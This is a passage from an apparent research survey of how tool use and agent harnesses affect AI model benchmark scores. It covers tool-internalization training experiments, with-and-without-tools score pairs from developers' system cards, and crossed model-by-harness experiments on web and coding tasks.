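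Cui and colleagues then trained a model to work without its tools. They first taught it to predict what a tool would return. During reinforcement learning, they withheld the real output more and more often, and the model had to write its own version and continue from that. The tool still ran in the background, and the model was rewarded for matching the hidden result. An additional loss trained it to continue as it would have with the real output. After 500 of the 600 steps, it received no real tool output.

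The internalization rate on computation-bound questions reached 0.42, and the model averaged 74.3 across three groups of benchmarks, compared with 70.8 for the twin. Without the early practice at predicting tool output, the rate was 0.18. Removing the tools abruptly at step 250 gave 0.27, and penalizing the model for each call gave 0.13. Discouraging calls reduces tool use but doesn't teach the model to do what the tools did.

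This model also had more instruction than its twin, because it learned from the output of specialised text readers and chart parsers. Its 3.5-point lead shows that a model can absorb some of these tools' abilities, but ordinary training with tools might not achieve the same. The largest lead over the twin, 11.9 points, also fits the information-bound explanation poorly, because it came on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, where lost detail ought to limit learning most. Part of that lead came from a drop in the twin's score to 73.3%, from the original model's 78.5%.

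### When the training teaches only tool use

After training with tools, a model can also perform much worse without them than with them. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models tools that locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate their distance, and work out how an object or camera is oriented. They taught Qwen3-VL-8B to use these tools, collected its successful attempts, and wrote a second version of each that replaced the tool calls with plain reasoning stating what the tools had found. They then trained the model on both versions. The table gives accuracy on their benchmark of 516 six-option questions.

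| What the model trained on | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.3% | 66.5% | 31.2 |
| Final answers only | 52.7% | 52.1% | −0.6 |
| Tool-use version only | 42.2% | 89.0% | 46.8 |
| Written-evidence version only | 71.1% | 62.6% | −8.5 |
| Both versions | 72.7% | 91.3% | 18.6 |

The tool gap ranges from −8.5 to 46.8 points, although the starting model and the tools are the same in every row. A wide gap may therefore be due as much to how the developer trained the model as to how hard the questions are without tools.

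The model trained only on tool use scored 42.2% without tools, while training on final answers alone gave 52.7%. Zhou and colleagues report the same 52.7% for reinforcement learning without tools. Tool training here left the model about 10 points below what it could have reached by practising without tools. Ma and colleagues found no such shortfall with cropping. One likely reason is that their models could earn the full reward by answering without a tool call, so they kept practising the whole task. In *SpatialCLI*, the successful attempts taught the model to get positions and distances from a tool. The loss excluded the tool's output, as is usual, so the model had no direct practice at producing those values.

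The length of the answers also suggests that the model trained only on tool use was poorly prepared for a test without tools. When the tools were missing, it wrote 6,049 tokens per question, more than twice as many as the original model. The model trained on both versions wrote 274. The 42.2% may understate what the model trained only on tool use could do after a little practice at answering without tools.

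The benchmark especially suits these tools because its designers used specialised vision models to gather and check the evidence behind each question. Averaged over five benchmarks, the original model scored 35.7% without tools and 56.7% with them. The fully trained model scored 62.9% without tools and 73.2% with them. The gap between scores with and without tools still fell by about half, from 21.0 points to 10.3, while both scores rose.

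### Banning the tool from the start

A model may stop using a tool even if nobody removes it. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) started with Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already learned to zoom, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. Early on, it used the zoom tool in about 20% of its attempts, but by step 80 this had fallen to close to 2%. Over the same period, its accuracy on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 questions about height, location and orientation, rose to 59.2%. The model reached that score with almost no use of the tool, though it was still available.

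A matching model that could not zoom at any point in this training reached 58.1%, 1.1 points lower. Kim and colleagues argue that the early zooming served as scaffolding by giving the other model more varied experience to learn from, and that the benefit remained after the zooming stopped.

A difference of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that conclusion. The twins in the crop-and-zoom experiment usually differed by more than that at any one checkpoint, so two training runs can end this far apart for reasons unrelated to the tool. Both of Kim and colleagues' models also started from weights that had already learned to zoom, so the ban covered only the last stage of training. Their other results suggest that varied attempts matter more than the tool. Rewarding the model for zooming kept it zooming but hardly improved accuracy. Encouraging more varied attempts gave the best accuracy, even though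 the model zoomed less and less.

### Removing search

A search engine can supply facts that aren't in a model's weights, so losing it should hurt performance more than losing a cropping tool. Samuel and colleagues tested a model pretrained with retrieved text. Without that text, it recalled fewer facts than a comparable model that had never had any. There seems to be no equally complete experiment for search learned later, through reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained a comparable model without search, but the results described earlier don't include their search-trained model with search switched off.

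The closest evidence comes from Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use Python and search Wikipedia. Their method, CARL, estimates the chance of a correct final answer before and after each step of tool use, and credits the step with the change. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model searched less often when it already knew the answer.

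Without tools, the trained models performed almost exactly as they had before training. The larger one scored 74.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, up from 74.2%, and 91.4% on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, down from 91.6%. None of the smaller model's accuracy scores changed by more than 0.3 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training "does not create tool dependence."

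These tests were unlikely to reveal much dependence on tools. Without tools, the larger model could already solve 97% of the GSM8K questions at least once in five attempts, so it had little need for Python. MMLU was not among the training tasks. The tool-free comparison leaves out the benchmarks on which the models had learned to search, which would have been the most informative.

A second check came closer to removing search. Kumar and colleagues chose 200 questions that the models could answer from memory, made the models search for each one, and replaced the results with useless content.

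| What the search returned | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The larger model's score fell by 2.5 points, or five questions, when the search engine returned an empty result. Irrelevant and garbled text lowered scores more, so evaluators should not treat a broken search engine as equivalent to no search engine.

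The models lost so little partly because Kumar and colleagues picked questions that the untrained model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without tools. Most questions that call for search don't meet that condition. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model failed all five attempts on 93% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require several linked facts. With search, the trained model answered 30.4% correctly. Most of that score would disappear without search, unless training had added a great many facts to the weights. Search quality also mattered a great deal, since accuracy rose to 45.0% when Kumar and colleagues replaced the simple word-matching search with a commercial service.

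Some researchers infer what a model knows from its behaviour while search is still available. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to search for information about images answered more questions correctly without searching after the training. The paper attributes this to better recall and reasoning from the model's internal knowledge. But the model could also have learned to stop looking up answers it already knew. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and searches on 30 of those 40 anyway. It then gets 10 right without searching. If training makes it search on only 5 of the 40, that number rises to 35, although the model knows no more than before. Testing the model with search switched off for every question, before and after training, would distinguish the two explanations.

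The same test would help distinguish two agents with equal scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, describes one agent that searches and answers from the results, and another that ignores the search engine and answers just as accurately from memory. Without search, the first agent would probably score much lower, while the second would keep its score. With search available, the first should score higher on questions about events after training, because only an agent that searches can find the answers.

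### An agent that learns without changing its weights

A system can also improve at using tools while the model stays the same. In *EvoTER*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a fixed model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to control a robot arm. After each round of practice, the system wrote procedures for choosing tools, setting their inputs, checking the outcome and recovering from mistakes. It kept a revision only if the success rate on complete tasks went up. Across 50 simulated household tasks, the procedures raised the success rate from 53.6% to 80.4%.

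The researchers then stopped the agent from revising its procedures and removed one group of tools at a time, with five attempts at each of 10 tasks. The agent could still make a new plan with the remaining tools. It succeeded in 92% of attempts with every tool available, 50% without the tools for detecting and outlining objects, and 40% without those for planning movements. Removing a separate network that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements caused the largest drop, to 28%.

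These losses are far larger than any that followed the removal of a cropping tool. One plausible reason is that the systems learn differently. EvoTER stores what it learns as instructions for particular tools, which are of little use once those tools are gone. Practice did not change the model's weights, so the model could not have absorbed any of the tools' abilities. But robot tasks may also depend more on tools. Repeating the test without the written procedures would show how much of the loss comes from relying on them. The effects also varied widely by task. Success at sorting bottles fell to zero without the planning tools but was still 80% without the movement network. Success at stirring vegetables fell to zero without the movement network and to 20% without the planning tools.

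### From small models to frontier systems

The models trained in these experiments have 3 to 35 billion parameters, and most of the reinforcement learning runs lasted a few hundred steps or less. Developers of frontier models probably train with more tools and for much longer, which could lead a model to absorb more of what its tools do or to depend on them more. The gaps measured here are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gaps in frontier models.

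*SpatialCLI* offers some evidence on the effect of model size. With tools, the trained models with 8, 27 and 35 billion parameters scored 91.3%, 91.7% and 91.9% on its benchmark. Without tools, they scored 72.7%, 76.3% and 75.0%. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that larger models can absorb more from the training. But the differences are small for a test of 516 questions, and the largest model has only about 3 billion active parameters. Across the five benchmarks, the tools raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 21.0 points before this training, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, by only 6.1 points. On the *SpatialCLI* benchmark, however, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48.8% to 72.9%.

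Some conclusions hold for models of any size. The tool gap follows arithmetically from the numbers of repaired and spoiled answers, so a rising score with tools doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at using them. Missing information also limits models of every size, because no amount of training lets a model see detail that the software discarded or know about a page written after training ended. With Python, the limit is instead the length of the calculation, as in the budget theorem.

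Outsiders can often run a frontier model with and without a tool and measure the difference in performance. But they can't train an otherwise identical model without the tool, because that requires the developer's starting weights, data and computing power. So if the original model does badly without the tool, they can't directly tell whether it would have done better had it been trained without it.

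## Scores with and without tools, as developers report them

Some developers of frontier models test the same model with and without tools and publish both scores in a system card or model card, a document that describes a new model and how its developer tested it. These models are far larger than the ones in the training experiments. But developers often change more than the tools between the two runs, and each chooses its own test conditions.

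### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, some with images. Most of the Claude figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026). DeepSeek reports scores with and without tools for its own models in the card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the copy hosted by DeepInfra (*DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*) also shows competitors' scores. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, compiled its figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's launch documents.

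| Model | No tools | With tools | Tool gap | Where the pair appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | R&D World, from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | R&D World, from OpenAI |
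| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | Anthropic, citing published results |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | Anthropic, citing published results |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | DeepInfra |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5% | 54.7% | 14.2 | DeepInfra |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 37.7% | 48.2% | 10.5 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | DeepSeek |

From Anthropic's Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1, the HLE score rose by 4.1 points without tools but only 0.3 points with them, so the gain from using tools shrank by 3.8 points. Someone who saw only the scores with tools would miss most of the improvement in what the model can do without them.

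DeepSeek's model improved differently between the preview and the official release. Its score with tools rose by 11.8 points, with 5.0 from higher accuracy without tools and 6.8 from a wider gap between the scores with and without them. DeepSeek says that the release has "greatly enhanced agentic capabilities", which is consistent with the wider gap. But according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a site that collects developers' scores, DeepSeek's model card does not describe the tools, so a better search engine or a larger token budget could explain part of the wider gap.

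Tools can also reverse a ranking. Opus 4.8 is 7 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 without tools and 2 points behind with them. DeepSeek's model may be better at searching, or DeepSeek may have given it better tools.

Different models can gain the same number of points from tools. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gained 7.0 points, but Gemini had missed 55.6% of the questions without tools and Opus 5 only 43.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than Opus 4.6 without tools and lower with them, so its small gain probably reflects weaker tool use or weaker tools. Fable 5.1 has the highest score without tools in the table, so a more natural explanation for its small gain is that the model itself is strong.

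Fable 5.1 gained little from tools partly because its high tool-free score left less room for improvement, but it also gained a smaller share of the points it was missing, only 10% compared with about 22% for Opus 4.6. Fable 5.1 probably already knows many of the facts that Opus 4.6 had to look up, and searching and calculating seldom solve the questions it still fails. A less likely explanation is that HLE's practical ceiling is below 100% because some questions have faulty answers. With a ceiling of 70%, both models would have gained about 45% of the points still available, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 74.2% with tools for a newer model, so the ceiling is probably higher. To check these explanations, researchers would need the results for each question, including how many the model answered correctly without tools but incorrectly with them, but these pairs of scores are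 only averages.

### What changes along with the tools

In the run without tools, Mythos Preview could only reason. In the run with tools, Anthropic gave it web search, web page fetching, code execution, and programmatic tool calling, which lets the model write code that calls other tools. The harness also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens, and the model could use up to 3 million tokens in total. According to the card, no context window in Anthropic's tests exceeded 1 million tokens, so only the run with compaction could use more than that in total.

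The 7.9-point gap is the combined effect of all these changes. A long search needs compaction because retrieved pages fill the context, but compaction could also help a model without tools keep working on a hard problem. Anthropic could estimate the effect of compaction and the token budget by giving the model without tools compaction and the same 3 million tokens. If its score rose from 56.8% to 59%, for example, the tools would account for 5.7 of the 7.9 points.

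Mythos Preview's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose as Anthropic allowed it more tokens, with compaction extending the run. Extra tokens may help less on HLE, since many of its questions don't need a long search.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, can affect scores as much as tools do. All Things How, a technology site, lists HLE scores for Claude Opus 4.7 that range from 43.0% at low effort to 55.4% at the second-highest setting, with 54.7% at the highest. That 12.4-point spread is wider than most of the tool gaps in the table. Scores with and without tools are therefore hard to compare unless both come from the same setting, as they do for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic ran at maximum effort.

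Developers mean different things by "with tools". According to LLM Reference, Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 a command-line shell and a browser, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the answers. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Mythos Preview. Google tested Deep Research Max, a complete research product, with web search. In another entry on the site, the model could use at most 1 million tokens, a third of Mythos Preview's limit. Developers also block different websites and treat answers found online differently, which affects only the score with tools.

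Safeguards add a further complication. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters for dangerous topics. Three published pairs for these weights give three different gaps:

| Version | No tools | With tools | Tool gap | Where the pair appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | R&D World, from Anthropic |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | Anthropic |
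| Fable 5 with fallback | 53.3% | 63.0% | 9.7 | DeepInfra |

"Fallback" means that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the questions that Fable 5's filters block. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE when the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested it, and scored 53% with the fallback's answers included. If the refused questions are of typical difficulty, having a model about 9 points weaker answer 9% of the test lowers the score by less than 1 point. Most of the drop from 59.0% to 53.3% must therefore have another cause, such as a different prompt, effort setting or grader. The third pair may combine an outside tester's score without tools and Anthropic's own score with tools, in which case the gap of 9.7 points would not measure the effect of tools.

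A test without tools doesn't necessarily measure reasoning either. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on BrowseComp without tools or extended thinking to estimate how many answers had leaked into its training data, and the model scored 24.0%. Some of its responses were long and worked towards the answer by elimination. Among responses of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. With tools and maximum effort, the model scored 86.9%, but the 63-point difference includes the effect of turning thinking back on.

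### Charts, figures and screenshots with Python

Anthropic's image tests provide a more controlled comparison than HLE because they don't involve web search. The model works at maximum effort both with and without tools, which let it crop the image or analyse it with Python. FigQA has questions about figures from biology papers, and CharXiv Reasoning has questions about charts from scientific papers. ScreenSpot-Pro is the screenshot test described earlier. All the scores come from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, and each is an average of five runs.

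| Benchmark | Model | No tools | With Python | Tool gap | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA | Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% | 9.3 | 46% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 58.5% | 75.1% | 16.6 | 40% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | 76.7% | 17.4 | 43% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | 7.1 | 51% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% | 17.4 | 45% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 85.1% | 12.0 | 45% |
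| ScreenSpot-Pro | Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% | 13.3 | 65% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 83.1% | 25.4 | 60% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% | 82.4% | 17.4 | 50% |

Mythos Preview has the smallest gap between its scores with and without tools on every benchmark, but it also gained the largest share of the points it was missing without tools. Here, unlike on HLE, limited room for improvement is enough to explain the smaller gap, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Mythos Preview makes the least use of Python.

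The gains are largest on ScreenSpot-Pro, where cropping could plausibly help a lot because the target covers less than 0.1% of the screen on average. But GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% without tools, almost exactly the same as Mythos Preview with Python, so a newer model may not need the tool for most of these tasks. The published scores don't show whether Astra gets more detail from the initial image or makes better use of the same detail.

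Even these pairs depend on Anthropic's choices about the harness. In earlier system cards, the only tool was a cropping function. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a Python environment with image-analysis libraries and retested its older models under the new conditions. The gap between scores with and without tools in an older card therefore measures the effect of cropping alone.

Anthropic also replaced the model that graded answers to FigQA and CharXiv. The old grader sometimes failed to return a mark in the right format, particularly when the model under test had written a long record of tool use. These failures lower the score with tools more than the score without them, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. The new procedure also shows the grader the model's reasoning. This made almost no difference, except that Opus 4.6's score on CharXiv fell noticeably, so its scores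 with and without tools on that test are less certain than the others.

Google's claim for Gemini 3 Flash is harder to assess. In January 2026, Doshi wrote that code execution gives a "consistent 5-10% quality boost across most vision benchmarks," which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the model scores 80% without code, a relative gain of 5–10% is only 4–8 points. Because Doshi wrote "most," some benchmarks may show no improvement. One customer Doshi cites, a company that checks building plans, reported a 5% gain in accuracy on its own documents. These gains are smaller than most of Anthropic's, but the tests and models differ, so this doesn't show that Gemini uses Python less well.

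OpenAI's 2025 announcement of o3 doesn't show how much the image tools added to the model's scores, because it compared the new models with their predecessors rather than with o3 running without those tools. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V* and credited reasoning with images for large gains, but better training could have produced much of the improvement even without the tools.

A rise in published scores can also reflect both a change of tools and a change in scoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 had a strict pass rate of 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on real documents, and that it reached 72.7% in Anthropic's own harness and 87.6% with Python added. Python may well account for the rise from 72.7% to 87.6%. The rise from 29.8% to 72.7% is too large to attribute to the harness without knowing whether the later scores use the same strict rule.

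### How Python helped to exhaust a mathematics contest

The AIME school competition leaves little room for higher scores. Because its answers are whole numbers, a model can often search for one with a short program instead of finding the intended argument. With 256 attempts at each problem, even the small model that Lin and Xu trained with Python solved 29 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, compared with 26 for the original model working only in text.

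If a model already solves 90% of AIME problems without tools, Python can add at most 10 points, or three problems. A perfect score with Python doesn't show whether the model needed the interpreter for those three problems or used it only to check its arithmetic. By April 2026, Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview described AIME as a popular benchmark of the previous year that was now saturated.

Anthropic replaced it with the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for six proofs. A program can help find a proof but can't supply one just by searching for a number. Removing the interpreter and asking for proofs made the contest much harder for Opus 4.6, which scored 42.3%, while Mythos Preview scored 97.6% without tools.

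The same problem affects ArXivMath, a set of 49 questions based on research papers from June 2026. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, with four runs per question. That is 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196, and the difference of five answers could come from only two questions. The difference is therefore a poor measure of how much Python helps with research mathematics. Some of the papers may also have been in the model's training data, which Anthropic had not checked.

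### The footnotes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra table

Scores are even harder to compare when one table covers models from several developers. The footnotes to OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra describe many differences in test conditions, including a special harness for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort level, so two numbers in the same column may come from different effort levels.

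On HLE, the table gives only scores with tools, which are 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1. The figures for the Claude models match those in Anthropic's system card. If OpenAI copied them from there, the row compares scores obtained with different tools, budgets and graders. Astra's score with tools is also below the 60.9% that Fable 5.1 scored without them. Without a tool-free score for Astra, readers can't tell whether its lower score comes from less knowledge, worse searching or a less helpful harness.

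ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating buttons, has scores only for models without tools. The 87.3% listed for Fable 5 comes from Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. This probably makes little difference on ScreenSpot-Pro. OpenAI made the same substitution on ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, where it matters more because Fable 5's filters block many of the tasks. OpenAI also removed ExploitGym's six-hour limit for its own models, but says this had little effect.

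On the extended set of FrontierCode, a test of software changes, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated clean-up and needless test files, but says it did not tune the instruction for the test. The benchmark fails a model for editing files outside the task. Anthropic had found that asking Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such edits, but reported the model's score without that instruction. Astra's extra instruction could therefore explain its 0.9-point lead.

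A developer can reduce these differences by rerunning other companies' models itself. OpenAI did so for HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, using the same grader and length adjustment for each model. Fable 5 scored 60.9% in OpenAI's run and 63.3% in Anthropic's. Astra's 63.4% on OpenAI's scale is therefore ahead of OpenAI's score for Fable 5 but about level with Anthropic's. Even in the rerun, Claude Opus 5 answered any questions that Fable 5.1 refused, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 reflects both models.

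A benchmark's limits can also distort results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent software vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to a limit of 300 turns. With similar settings and fewer runs hitting such limits, the same model scored 11.5%. Astra scored 39.0%, so its lead over Sol shrinks only from 33.5 to 27.5 percentage points, but its score goes from about 7 times Sol's to about 3.4 times.

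### Missing halves of pairs

Many recent results omit at least one of the two scores needed to calculate a tool gap. OpenAI's table has no tool-free HLE score for Astra and no HLE score at all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 also leaves both HLE entries for Sol blank. Anthropic plots only results with tools for its corrected version of CritPt, a set of physics research problems. Google's announcement for Gemini 3 Flash gives a range of gains but not the tool-free scores used to calculate them.

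Anthropic published HLE scores with and without tools for Fable 5.1, but its Claude Fable 5.2 page gives only the score with tools. That score rose from 65.6% for Fable 5.1 to 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The earlier card gave Fable 5.1 a slightly lower 65.0%. The Fable 5.2 page reports Chartography, a chart-reading test, only without tools, where the score rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. Neither version could call a tool on Chartography, so the improvement must come from the model or from other parts of the test setup. The 8.6-point gain on HLE could come from greater knowledge, better searching or a changed harness, and readers can't separate these causes using only the with-tools scores.

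## Experiments that run one model under several harnesses

When a new model scores higher than the last one, a launch table often doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from its harness. Researchers can separate the two with a crossed design, in which they run several models in several harnesses and every pairing attempts the same tasks. Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Some report that changing it can move a score more than changing the model, while others find almost no difference.

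### Main effects and interactions

Here is an invented example in which two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Model B | 55 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Average | 52.5 | 61.5 | 57 |

A factor's main effect is the difference it makes, averaged over the other factor. The main effect of the harness is 61.5 − 52.5 = 9 points, and the main effect of the model is 57.5 − 56.5 = 1 point. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Moving to harness 2 adds 15 points to model A's score but only 3 to model B's, so the interaction is 12 points. Without an interaction, both models would gain 9 points, and A would be 1 point ahead under either harness.

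A's average lead of 1 point is a poor summary of these results, because B leads by 5 points in harness 1 and A leads by 7 in harness 2. An evaluator who used only one harness would report a clear winner, but which model won would depend on the harness.

Researchers often divide the variation in scores between these effects. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then, as Zhang and colleagues write it,

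Var(B) = Var_M[E_H(B)] + Var_H[E_M(B)] + interaction

The first term is the variance of the models' averages and the second is the variance of the harnesses' averages. In the example, the four scores have a variance of 29.5. The harness accounts for 20.25 of it, the model for 0.25 and the interaction for 9.

Using the same tasks for every harness lets researchers compare harnesses task by task, so they don't mistake differences in task difficulty for effects of the harness. To see how much a result depends on the particular tasks, they often use a bootstrap, which draws a new list of tasks at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between harnesses. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results give a 95% interval.

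### Web and research tasks

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. Only three benchmarks ended up with two harnesses to compare. The researchers removed the second harness from a fourth after finding examples from the test in that harness's prompt.

One of the three is Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which controls the browser through automation software, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would favour one company's models. Kapoor and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their scores were only two points apart. Those two runs differ in both model and harness, so the harness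 may account for only part of the difference in cost.

On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published research, a harness designed for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. If the two harnesses were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the specialised one would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time. The comparisons are not fully independent, because some use the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

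Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, filled a complete grid of five models and three harnesses. GAIA asks questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each pairing made three attempts at 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with reasoning mode switched off for every model. The harnesses organised the work differently:

- ReAct runs a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
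- Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work into three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends the work back.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the Level 2 results. A fault in Anthropic's service ended 242 of these attempts, all by Claude models in the second and third harnesses, and the percentages exclude those attempts.

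| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap if faulty attempts count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

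Starace's headline figure, which excludes the faulty attempts, is that Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater than in ReAct. Starace prefers to exclude them because neither the model nor the harness design caused the fault. But the fault arose when the model tried to open a web address that compaction had removed from the context, so it probably affected long attempts at hard questions. Excluding those would inflate the scores of the two harnesses in which the fault occurred. If the faulty attempts count as wrong, Opus still scored 14 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater, with a 95% interval of 6 to 22.

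GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 points from the same change, and the interval for that gain includes zero. The 6-point gap between its best and worst scores is also weak evidence of a harness effect, because chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of three scores.

The harnesses affected the models differently. A regression test for an interaction between model and harness gave p < 0.0001 regardless of how Starace treated the faults. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 7 points in ReAct and trailed it by 4 in planner-then-executor, although a 4-point difference on 86 questions could be due to chance.

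Much of the gap for Opus may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work. ReAct gave the models a web browser to operate, while the other two harnesses gave them a search tool and a text editor. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, and their scores differed by only 1 point for Opus and 3 for Sonnet. Organisation mattered much more for Haiku, which scored 26 points lower in planner-then-executor than in Planner-Actor-Rater, and for Gemini, which scored 11 points higher.

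### Coding tasks

Comparisons of coding agents include some of the widest gaps between harnesses and some of the narrowest. On a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, Kapoor and colleagues' general-purpose harness scored lower than SWE-agent in 11 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite some of the larger differences from the leaderboard: Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

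Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing each of three models under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness does not compress the context, retry failed calls or check the model's work. The improved harness adds compression, retries and simpler tool descriptions. The full harness also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The table gives the average of two runs.

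| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The reported variance due to harnesses was 7.8 times the variance due to models, with the interaction between harness and model included in both. When the interaction is counted separately, harnesses account for about 88% of the variance in the table, models for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

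A result like this was likely because Zhang and colleagues picked three models with very similar scores on a coding leaderboard and designed three harnesses to differ as much as possible in reliability. Their grid is still good evidence that the additions help, since every model improved at each step. The evidence on rankings is weaker. The ranking reversed in six of the nine possible comparisons of two models under two harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

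Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in pass rates. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, pass rates under any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

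Fifty tasks are too few to rule out differences that would matter on a leaderboard. If one task in ten had a different outcome in two harnesses, the confidence interval for the difference in their scores would extend almost 9 points either way. The harnesses differed much more clearly in token use, with one using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each harness also had typical failures that were the same for both models. Goose runs mostly failed through faulty reasoning, OpenHands-SDK runs often failed at verification or ran out of turns, and OpenCode runs tended to idle until they timed out.

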